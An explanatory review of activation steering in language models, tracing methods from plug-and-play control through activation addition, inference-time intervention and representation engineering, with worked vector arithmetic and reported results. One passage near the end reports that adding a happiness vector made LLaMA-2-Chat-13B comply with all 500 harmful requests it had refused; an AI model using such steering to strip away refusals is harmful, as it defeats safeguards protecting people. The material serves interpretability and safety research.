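# Activation steering of language models, from activation addition to persona vectors

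## What it means to steer a model through its activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. Usually, a researcher finds one fixed list of numbers that represents a property of text, such as flattery or refusal, and adds it to the model's own numbers at a chosen point in the computation. The output then shows more of the property, or less if the researcher subtracts the list. The prompt and the model's trained parameters stay the same. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple procedure that needs only two short prompts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys steering and closely related methods, drawing on more than 130 papers.

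### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. An activation is the list the model computes for a token at a given layer. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that Turner and colleagues used, each activation is 1,600 numbers long. These numbers specify a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, so activations have distances and directions between them, like places on a map.

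Each layer computes an update from the current list of numbers and adds it to the list. Part of the update comes from attention, which carries information over from earlier tokens, and part from a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that handles each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture. *Talking Heads* gives an example in which parts of a model write a feature into a few dimensions of the stream and later layers read it out. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway through the model, every later layer can therefore read it.

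After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the latest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes, and steering can act in all of them. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, describe steering as adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the output of one layer during an otherwise ordinary forward pass. The later layers then process the result as they would any other input.

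### A property as a direction

Take many texts that flatter the reader and many comparable texts that do not. The activations of any two texts differ for all sorts of reasons, including topic, length and wording. Averaging within each group should wash most of that out, and subtracting one average from the other leaves an arrow that points from "not flattering" towards "flattering". This is the mean difference, which papers also call difference-in-means or DiffMean:

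v = (1/N) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/M) Σ aⱼ⁻

Here the aᵢ⁺ are the activations on N positive examples, the aⱼ⁻ are the activations on M negative examples, and v is the steering vector. The assumption that a property has a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis, and researchers dispute it.

For example, suppose each activation has only three numbers, and the positive examples average (2, 1, 0) while the negative ones average (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0, −1). The middle number has the same average in both groups, so its entry in v is 0 and steering along v doesn't change it.

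Now a new prompt arrives, and at the chosen layer the model computes the activation h = (1, 2, 1). The most common intervention is addition:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength. With α = 1 the result is (3, 2, 0), and with α = 2 it is (5, 2, −1). Setting α = −1 pushes away from the property and gives (−1, 2, 2).

The other common intervention is directional ablation, which removes from h whatever lies along v:

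h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

The dot product h·v multiplies matching entries and sums them, which gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and v·v is 5. The component of h along v is therefore v/5, or (0.4, 0, −0.2), and subtracting it from h leaves (0.6, 2, 1.2). The dot product of this result with v is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the result has no component along v.

Addition and subtraction move every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's own component along v and leaves an activation with no such component unchanged. Subtracting v once took h to (−1, 2, 2), whose dot product with v is −4, whereas ablation would have brought the dot product to zero. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats addition and ablation as the two popular ways to apply a vector. *Angular Steering* (2025) objects to both because addition depends heavily on getting the coefficient right and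 ablation is all or nothing.

Steering coefficients from two papers can't be compared without knowing how each paper scaled its vector. Many papers rescale the vector to length 1 before using it. In the toy case, v has length √5, about 2.24, so the rescaled vector needs a coefficient 2.24 times as large to produce the same change in the activations.

### The recipe and its choices

Most methods follow the same steps. The researcher chooses contrasting inputs, records the model's activations on them and computes a vector. The researcher then chooses the layer, token positions and coefficient for the intervention, runs the steered model and measures its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Huang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) summarizes this process as locating a representation and then steering with it. Every step involves a choice, and much of the field's history consists of researchers changing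 one choice while keeping the others.

The inputs are often contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property of interest. A pair might be one question with two opposite answers, or one question preceded by two opposite instructions. Wehner and colleagues prefer pairs to unrelated groups of text because pairs isolate the property better, though they can be hard to obtain. They also warn that if the answers are labeled A and B and the flattering one is always A, the vector will partly encode the letter. Other methods use no contrasting inputs. They search for a vector that makes the desired output more likely, or pick one from a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into many rarely active features).

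Recording the activations requires choosing a layer, a component and a token. The component is usually the residual stream, though some methods read from single attention heads. For multiple-choice questions the natural token is the answer letter, but free text has no obvious equivalent. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares three options from earlier work: the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last prompt token.

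Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared the mean difference with other ways of calculating a steering vector, and it performed best in six. The next best was the weight vector of a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell positive from negative activations. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the direction also depends on the groups of examples, the positions and the scaling rule, so two teams that both report a vector for honesty may have different vectors.

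Next, the researcher has to choose the layers and tokens at which to apply the vector. Many methods steer at one layer near the middle of the model, while others steer at every layer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) allows steering on every token, including the prompt, or only on the tokens the model generates. It also tests a rule that pushes tokens harder the further their activations fall below a threshold. Varying the strength by token is still unusual. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), most methods either steer at a single position or apply one coefficient everywhere.

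The coefficient is the hardest part to get right in practice. Fan and colleagues class an answer as under-steered if it lacks the property, over-steered if it no longer answers the prompt coherently, and successful if it has the property and still makes sense. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing as a caring peer, and had another language model label about 1.4 million outputs. As the coefficient rose, under-steering steadily fell and over-steering grew, while success rose and then fell. For some concepts a wide range of coefficients worked, but for others the model went almost straight from no effect to nonsense. Averaged over all the coefficients they tried, mean-difference vectors succeeded in only 16 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. That average includes many badly chosen coefficients, so it understates what a tuned vector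 can do, but it gives a fair idea of how much tuning is needed.

Evaluating steering means measuring both steerability and side effects. Steerability is how far, and how consistently, the behaviour changes as the coefficient rises. Side effects are all the other changes in the output, such as lost fluency or wrong answers to unrelated questions. Papers often omit side effects; only 35 per cent of those surveyed by Wehner and colleagues reported how steering affected the model's general capabilities.

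*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which mainly studies why models sometimes derail, illustrates the full steering procedure. The study used 50 of its 100 items to build the vector. It took the average activation on items where the model derailed, subtracted the average on the rest of those items, and rescaled the result to length 1. The activations came from layer 40, where a probe could already distinguish the two groups and half the network remained for the intervention to affect. On the other 50 items, the researchers added the vector at every token position, multiplied by various coefficients α, including α = 0 as a control. They always took the most probable next token, so that random sampling could not cause differences between outputs.

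### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone can prompt a model by typing an instruction, which needs no other preparation. The instruction takes up some of the model's context on every request and no longer applies once the user deletes it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, so it requires a dataset, the computing power to adjust parameters, and control over the training. Its changes stay in the weights, and the sure way to undo them is to restore a saved copy of the earlier model.

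Steering requires access to the model's internals, so people who can reach a model only through a chat window or an ordinary commercial interface cannot do it. Finding the vector takes little computation. Turner and colleagues need two forward passes, one for each prompt in a single pair. Hundia and colleagues use 300 pairs per behaviour, which takes 600 passes and no training. Adding the vector during generation takes almost no extra computation, and the operator can change the coefficient for each request or set it to zero, which restores the original model exactly.

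Searching for good settings is the demanding part of steering. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. With 50 validation questions per run, they had to generate and score 5,500 answers before the vector was ready to use. Single-letter answers are quick to check, but long free-text answers that need a judge take much more work to score. The search must also be repeated for every new behaviour or model.

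The three approaches overlap. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a constant vector to the output of an MLP is the same as changing that layer's bias, a trained parameter. Researchers can also build directional ablation into the weights, so it needs no intervention at run time. *Steer Like the LLM* describes prompting as a kind of activation steering, since an instruction also shifts the activations of later tokens, though by a different amount at each token.

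### What a shared instrument would have to do

Changing one behaviour in one model with one vector shows that the effect exists, but other people need more evidence before they can rely on the method. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that the literature has mostly concentrated on constructing vectors and left open how to test them for practical use. Five requirements seem reasonable for a technique that different groups will share.

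1. It works on new models and new behaviours. Hundia and colleagues improved nearly every one of the five behaviours they tried on three models, but very unevenly. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer they were steering towards on 86 per cent of test questions both for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With the best layer from the full search, corrigibility rose to 100 per cent and sycophancy to 88, a gain of one question in 50.

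2. Users can set its strength in advance. Fan and colleagues found that probe-based vectors needed coefficients more than 20 times smaller on one of their models than on the other two. The layer looks more tractable. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by d′, the gap between the positive and negative averages along v divided by the typical spread within the groups, which they can compute from activations they already have. In multiple-choice tests, trying only the top three layers recovered a median of 97 per cent of the best achievable gain, with 15 runs instead of 110. They still had to find the coefficient by trial.

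3. Its failures are predictable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to forecast the outcome from the first few steered tokens. On concepts absent from its training data it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is useful for abandoning bad runs early but too low to vouch for any single answer. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict success on individual inputs from their position along v. This worked in multiple-choice tests when the two groups were well separated, and gave inconsistent results in free text.

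4. It beats cheaper alternatives at something. Wehner and colleagues counted 18 comparisons in which steering and related methods controlled behaviour better than prompting and 7 in which they did worse. They caution that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing such a method, which is a good reason to discount the tally.

5. Other groups reuse it without rebuilding it. Here it helps to keep the recipe apart from the vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* took over the mean difference and the addition step from earlier work unchanged, but it had to compute its own vector, choose its own layer and try its own coefficients. A shared recipe saves the next group from inventing a method. It does not spare them the calibration, and with most instruments the calibration is what the user expects the maker to have done.

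## From searched vectors to activation addition, 2020 to mid-2023

The steering method took its present form in 2023, but most of its parts are older. The oldest is arithmetic on word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a program that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear around it. Adding and subtracting these lists solves some analogies. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". By 2016 researchers had done much the same with image generators, making a face smile by moving along one direction in the network's internal space.

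Word2vec stores one fixed list of numbers for each word, whereas a language model computes new activations for every text. It was not obvious that the same arithmetic would work on activations, and the first attempts to steer language models through them relied on search.

### Searching for the right change

In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues wanted to control GPT-2's topic and tone without retraining it. They paired GPT-2 with a much smaller attribute model, which scores how well a text fits the desired property. For a topic such as science, the attribute model is only a word list, and the score depends on the total probability GPT-2 gives to those words coming next. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier.

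At every token, the method runs the language model, computes the score, and works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which specifies how to change each internal number to raise the score. It adjusts the numbers slightly in that direction and repeats this three to ten times before picking the next token. The numbers it changes are the keys and values, which attention stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones. On its own, this procedure soon produces unnatural text that scores well, so a second term keeps the output probabilities close to those of the unmodified model.

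Human judges found 11.1 per cent of ordinary GPT-2 passages on topic, against 46.9 per cent of those generated with the gradient updates. Fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Generating several steered passages and keeping the one with the best score raised the on-topic share to 51.7 per cent, while the same selection without steering reached only 15.8 per cent. Sentiment was harder to steer. The updates raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

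The method needs almost no preparation but takes a lot of computation to run. It makes 3 to 10 updates per token, each with a forward and a backward pass, so a 200-token answer needs 600 to 2,000 updates, and another answer of that length needs as many again. *GeDi* (2020), which describes a competing method, reports generating text 30 times as fast.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did the searching before generation began. They asked whether one vector could make GPT-2 write a given sentence word for word. They started with a random vector z of 768 numbers, added it to the activations at one layer, and adjusted it by gradient descent for up to 500 steps to make the target sentence x more probable, leaving the model's parameters alone:

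z* = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, z)

This worked almost perfectly with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) when the vector was added in the middle of the network. At layers 6 and 7 of 12, the output scored above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the target on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the vector before the first layer scored 34, and adding it just before the output scored 7. Random strings of tokens were harder to recover than sentences from books, so recovery evidently relied on what the model had learned about English. Such a vector has little practical value on its own, since the user must already have the sentence.

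Subramani and colleagues also ran a sentiment experiment that is much closer to present-day steering. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, searched for a vector for each sentence, averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other. This is the mean difference, computed on searched vectors instead of ordinary activations. They then added a multiple of it to the vector of a new sentence. For "the taste is excellent!", multiples of 0.5 and 1 changed nothing, 1.5 gave "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and 2 gave "the taste is unpleasant." Overall, the method performed about as well as several systems trained for the task, but the best specialised systems did significantly better.

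At 500 steps each, the 200 example sentences require up to 100,000 forward and backward passes. Rewriting each new sentence first requires a separate search.

### Two prompts and a subtraction

In activation addition, Turner and colleagues compute the vector directly from the model's activations on two short prompts, without a search. The steps below use "Love" and "Hate" as the pair and "I hate you because" as the user's prompt.

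1. Split both prompts into tokens, and add blank-space tokens to the end of the shorter one until the two have equal length.
2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activation of every token as it enters the chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the differences by a coefficient c.
5. Run the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled differences to its first positions, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

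For the i-th position this gives:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The steering vector in this method is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each position of the padded prompts. Nothing is added to the answer's tokens directly, but they change because attention carries information from the altered positions at the start. Turner and colleagues found that adding the differences further along the prompt steered more strongly, but changing the prompt's last token reliably broke the syntax.

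Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When the team replaced "Hate" with a blank prompt, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, the model still produced insults. However, "weddings" minus a blank worked very well, and the paper gives no rule for predicting which properties need an opposite prompt rather than a blank one.

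*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) presented the method in a preprint that August. Turner said that the paper was based on a web post, and that tests since then had made the team more confident that steering preserves the model's other abilities. A later revision, retitled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, added results on two newer models, OPT and LLaMA-3. Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, so the added results are not evidence of what anyone knew in 2023.

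### How well it worked

For the best-known result, the team gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said" and added the "weddings" vector with a coefficient of 1, trying one layer at a time. They counted a completion as successful if it contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Steering at layer 6 worked best, with over 90 per cent of completions succeeding, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The test is easy to pass, because the team had picked an opening that gave the model a chance to mention weddings, and a text that kept repeating "wedding" would also count as a success.

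A broader test produced much smaller effects. The team generated 100 steered and 100 unsteered continuations of "Did you know that" for each of several topics, then asked GPT-3.5 whether each continuation was about the topic. With a coefficient of 2, relevance rose by 5 to 20 per cent on every topic except "art".

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, provides better evidence that the wedding vector acts selectively. The team sampled 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Steering multiplied GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied it by 0.890 on wedding-related sentences and by 1.132 on unrelated ones. Steering therefore helped about as much as the prompt on wedding-related sentences, without making predictions worse on the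 others. However, a single word is a crude prompt, and a well-written instruction might have done better.

The team also checked for side effects on 29,774 factual sentences with a missing word, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. The wedding vector barely changed the model's chances of supplying the right word. This is reassuring about one vector at one strength, but it gives little idea of how a stronger vector would affect longer answers or reasoning, which the team did not test.

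The team used a coefficient of 10 for "Anger" minus "Calm", which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent, angry sentences, even though the steering vector made up about nine-tenths of the altered activation. Random vectors of the same length also changed the text noticeably but left it coherent, while random vectors scaled to match a coefficient of 1 had little visible effect. Random vectors also shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, which the team takes as a sign that the anger vector's effect is more targeted.

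The revision's experiments used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). For toxicity, the models continued random samples of 1,000 prompts from a standard collection, and an automatic service scored the continuations. For sentiment, they continued film reviews, with the aim of turning a negative review positive. Both tests measured disfluency as the perplexity of the output under a separate model.

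| Model | Toxicity | Disfluency, toxicity test | Negative reviews turned positive | Disfluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | .134 | 8.9 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, steered | .112 | 13.8 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | .114 | 6.3 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | .108 | 6.7 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Steering cut toxicity on OPT by about a sixth but raised disfluency by half. Both changes were small on LLaMA-3. Turner and colleagues claim the best results to date on reducing toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive. The toxicity claim holds up against the other methods in their comparison, most of which produced far less fluent text. The sentiment claim depends on the model. On OPT, PREADD, a rival method that works on the output probabilities, beat steering by turning 62.4 per cent of reviews positive, though at a disfluency of 67. Steering exceeded that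 rate only on LLaMA-3, where the team tested no rival methods. Prompting did poorly in these tests, but the prompt used on OPT raised toxicity from .134 to .200, so outperforming it is weak evidence that steering works better than prompting.

The striking sample texts also need some caution. The team discloses that it generated three pairs of completions for each demonstration and printed the one it found most compelling. It also printed failures, including a vector that was meant to make the model shout whenever it mentioned geese but produced rambling about death.

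The vectors had mixed results on other models. The wedding vector behaved similarly on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On Llama-13B, "Love" minus "Hate" worked again, but the anger vector failed, as did a vector that had made GPT-2-XL write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The team tested both failed vectors with the layer and coefficient used for GPT-2-XL, although Llama-13B has fewer layers and longer activation vectors. Different settings might have worked. The team describes the settings as fairly stable within a model, but those that work on one model may not work on another.

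A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also includes any unintended differences between them. This was the main criticism of activation addition in the December 2023 paper on its successor, contrastive activation addition.

### Steering towards true answers

At about the same time, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used many labelled examples to target one property, truthfulness. Their paper, *Inference-Time Intervention*, cites the web post on activation addition, but Turner and colleagues describe the two projects as independent.

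They started from a gap of about 40 percentage points between a probe's accuracy at classifying answers as true or false and the accuracy of the model's own answers. LLaMA-7B often answered falsely on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, yet a probe on its activations could usually tell a true answer from a false one. The comparison favours the probe, because guessing would get about half of its yes-or-no judgements right, but the best probe still reached 83 per cent.

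The method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token of a question and answer, ranked the heads by how well their probes did on held-out examples, and kept the best 48. While the model generates an answer, the method shifts the output x of each chosen head:

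x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength, which they set to 15. Scaling by σ lets one coefficient work for heads whose activations differ in size. Unlike in activation addition, the shift applies at every generated token. In each layer the shift is a constant vector, so researchers can also build it into the model's parameters.

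The method uses the probes to choose heads, but the probes' weights made poor steering directions. The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining every question. In one comparison, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 per cent without intervention, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the probes' weights, and 42.3 with the mean difference in activations between true and false answers. Shifting all the heads instead of a selected set gave only 35.4.

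In the main experiment, which used 5 per cent of the questions to find the directions, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent. Two versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions gained more. Alpaca rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent and Vicuna from 51.5 to 74.0. On LLaMA-7B, placing example questions with truthful answers before each question worked better than the intervention, giving 49.5 per cent, and combining the two gave 51.4. When LLaMA-7B had to rank ready-made answers by probability, the intervention raised its accuracy only from 25.7 to 25.9 per cent.

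The intervention made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, the paper's closest measure of lost fluency. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.16 to 2.48 on LLaMA-7B and from 2.63 to 3.36 on Vicuna. Perplexity therefore rose by more than a third for LLaMA-7B and about doubled for Vicuna. Stronger settings also made models reply "I have no comment" more often. Judging from Vicuna's scores, the share of its answers that were informative fell from about 93 to 84 per cent.

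Li and colleagues then applied the same directions and settings to three other question sets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The gains are modest, but they make it less likely that the directions had captured only quirks of TruthfulQA.

### What was new in 2023

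Turner and colleagues credit the term "steering vector" to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 had also subtracted one group average from another, scaled the result and found that the middle layers work best. Before that, Dathathri and colleagues had shown that changing a model's activations could control its output without changing its parameters.

The advance in 2023 was to get the direction without optimisation. Activation addition needs no gradients, so it works on any machine that can run the model and give access to its activations. Turner and colleagues found most of their prompt pairs within minutes. Inference-time intervention still trains probes, but only to choose where to intervene. Its best directions were simply differences between average activations.

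The change also made the results more informative about the models themselves. Gradient descent can find a vector that produces the desired text only through some accident of the network. A difference between activations on ordinary text comes from states the model already enters, so when adding it changes the output as expected, there is better reason to think the model normally uses that direction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a sister project with several of the same authors, shows a limit to that inference. Its network steers a mouse towards cheese, and subtracting a "cheese vector" makes the mouse ignore the cheese. The vector transfers to another maze only if the cheese lies within about two tiles of its original position, so it seems to encode cheese in a particular place.

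Researchers still had to search for some settings. Turner and colleagues usually tried layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20, and Li and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the steering strength. From 2024, researchers again optimised the vector itself, but to find one reusable direction instead of a new one for every sentence.

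## Representation engineering, October 2023

Turner et al. and Li et al. mainly wanted to change what a model writes. In October 2023, Zou, Phan et al., a larger group with many members at the Center for AI Safety, proposed a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*. They set out to find how models represent broad concepts such as honesty, harm and risk, to monitor those representations while a model runs, and to change them. They called the two parts of this work representation reading and representation control.

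Zou and colleagues also took a side in a dispute about how to study neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, tracing how individual neurons connect into circuits. They objected that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work, and that some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain through circuits alone. They preferred to study the joint activity of many neurons, as one school of cognitive neuroscience does with brains. The Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, *Representation Engineering*, compares the approach to an MRI scan.

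Reading and control are worth doing together because control helps test a reading. A direction that predicts honesty may only track something that happens to accompany honesty in the test data. If pushing activations along that direction also makes the model more or less honest, the reading deserves more trust. Accurate reading is weaker evidence that control will work, since a direction that reads a concept well may be useless for controlling it.

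### Linear artificial tomography

The group's standard reading method is linear artificial tomography, or LAT. It works as follows.

1. Design the stimuli. For a concept, put each text into a template about that concept. To read happiness, for example, the researcher gives the model a scenario followed by the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is". For a function, meaning something the model does, such as lying, put the same text after two opposite instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person.
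2. Record activations. For a concept, the default is the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For a function, use every token of the response.
3. Arrange the activations in pairs, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and rescale the differences to the same length.
4. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. This is the reading vector.

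To score a new text, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation with the reading vector.

The order of subtraction in step 3 matters. Suppose activations have two numbers, one that measures honesty and one that measures the length of the text. Suppose also that four honest-minus-dishonest differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, here (3, 0), which leaves only the variation in length, so the first principal component would point along length rather than honesty. For functions, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. That gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), which average to zero and vary most along honesty. For concepts, they usually pair texts at random, so the differences already point both ways.

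PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine which end represents the concept, so the sign has to be chosen separately. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework that includes PCA, uses the sign that gives positive examples the higher average score. One of its two versions of PCA also subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which has the same effect as including every difference with both signs.

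Sets of 5 to 128 stimuli (pairs, according to an appendix) were typically enough. Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because PCA needs no labels, but they use a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer. With such small sets, a few runs did much worse than average because the sample happened to vary in some superficial way that PCA picked up. In the toy example, if the lengths differed by 5 instead of 1, even the sign-reversed differences would vary most along length, though the mean difference would still be (3, 0).

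### Reading truthfulness

The main reading result comes from MC1, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question. The standard score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3 per cent across its 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions. When the researchers had the model rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, the average rose to 47.2 per cent. Choosing the answer with the highest LAT score gave 56.8 to 60.7 per cent, depending on the stimuli.

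The researchers tried three sets of stimuli: 50 questions from another benchmark, five examples that the 13B model had written itself, and six demonstration questions used with TruthfulQA. These different sources gave similar averages, so the direction is unlikely to fit just one dataset. The advantage of reading over asking the model varied a lot with model size. On the 7B model, asking gave 32.2 per cent and reading gave at least 55.0. On the 13B model, asking gave 50.3 and reading gave between 49.6 and 54.2.

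The researchers ran each question and candidate answer through the model, computed a score from the activations and used it to choose an answer. They did not change the activations or have the model generate text. The result shows that a single direction can extract information about truth from the activations, but not whether moving the activations along that direction would improve the model's own answers.

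Zou and colleagues conclude that the models are dishonest because they often knowingly give answers that conflict with what they internally represent as true. The result does not support so strong a claim. Standard scoring measures how probable a wording is, and a sentence stating a common misconception can be very probable, so a model could score badly without doing anything much like lying.

The choice of token also affects what a reading picks up. In one test, the researchers added a user's random guess about how truthful an answer was. When they read the 13B model at the last token, the default position, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 49.7 to 37.8 per cent. At the middle token of "truthfulness", earlier in the template, it stayed at 50.6 per cent, so the default position was evidently more affected by the user's opinion.

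The reading vector for honesty distinguished held-out examples with honest instructions from those with dishonest instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. The team turned it into a lie detector by adding up scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. The detector flagged some falsehoods, but it also responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a reply where the model said it would not use the gun. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent.

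### From reading to control

The simplest controller is the reading vector itself, which the researcher adds to the activations as in earlier steering methods. Its direction is the same for every input, which Zou and colleagues suspected made it less effective.

They computed their alternative, the contrast vector, separately for each input. For TruthfulQA, they ran the model on each question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a quarter of the difference to the activations in the ordinary run. They did this at every third layer over most of the network. Because a change at one layer alters the activations in later layers, they started with the earliest layer and recomputed the contrast before each new change.

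The third controller, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains the model to produce the shifted activations without the extra runs. It attaches low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the attention weights and leaves the original weights alone. The training target at each chosen layer is:

h_target = h + αv_c + βv_r

Here h is the original model's activation on a plain prompt, v_c is the contrast vector for the same input, and v_r is an optional reading vector. Training reduces the distance between the adapted model's activations and this target on the response tokens. For honesty, the team set α to 5 and β to 0, so the adapters learned from contrast vectors alone. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

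The table gives MC1 accuracy when the steered model ranks the answers by its own probabilities, so these results concern control. "Single prompt pair" is the team's variant of activation addition, which they found worked better than the original.

| Controller | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% | None |
| Single prompt pair | 33.7% | 38.8% | Negligible |
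| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% | Negligible |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% | Over three times the computation |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% | Negligible after training |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from the contrast vector on the 13B model. The reading vector gained much less, and on the 7B model it was only 0.4 points better than a single prompt pair. The reading vector came from general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA, whereas the contrast vector reflects how two instructions change the model's activations on the question it is answering. That makes the contrast vector more precise, but it can't be computed once and shared. It also requires running two prompts every time, which makes it similar to prompting, although Zou and colleagues found that simply instructing the model to be truthful didn't raise the standard score.

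LoRRA achieved much of the same gain but moved the extra computation into training. The team also used LoRRA in text-based games that score a player's immoral and power-seeking actions. Steering the 7B model away from both lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its average game reward fell only from 19.5 to 19.4.

### Add, amplify or project out

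A controller still needs a rule for combining it with the activations. Zou and colleagues collected three such rules, which they called operators. Linear combination is ordinary addition or subtraction, and projection is directional ablation. The piece-wise operation amplifies whichever side of the direction the activation is already on:

h′ = h + sign(h·v) v

With v = (2, 0, −1), the activation (1, 2, 1) has a dot product of 1 with v, so the operation adds v and gives (3, 2, 0). The activation (0, 2, 1) has a dot product of −1, so the operation subtracts v and gives (−2, 2, 2).

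Adding a vector meant to change a model's mood could also stop it from refusing harmful requests. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B refused all 500 harmful requests in a test set, and adding a sadness vector did not change this. When a happiness vector was added, the model complied with all 500.

Subtracting a direction had a more selective effect. To reduce memorised output, the group looked for a direction that separates famous quotations from invented ones. Subtracting it cut the share of famous quotations that LLaMA-2-13B completed word for word from 89.3 to 47.6 per cent, and subtracting a direction from famous literary openings cut it to 37.9 per cent. Shuffled versions of the vectors left the share above 85 per cent, so the drop did not come from the size of the change. Accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent.

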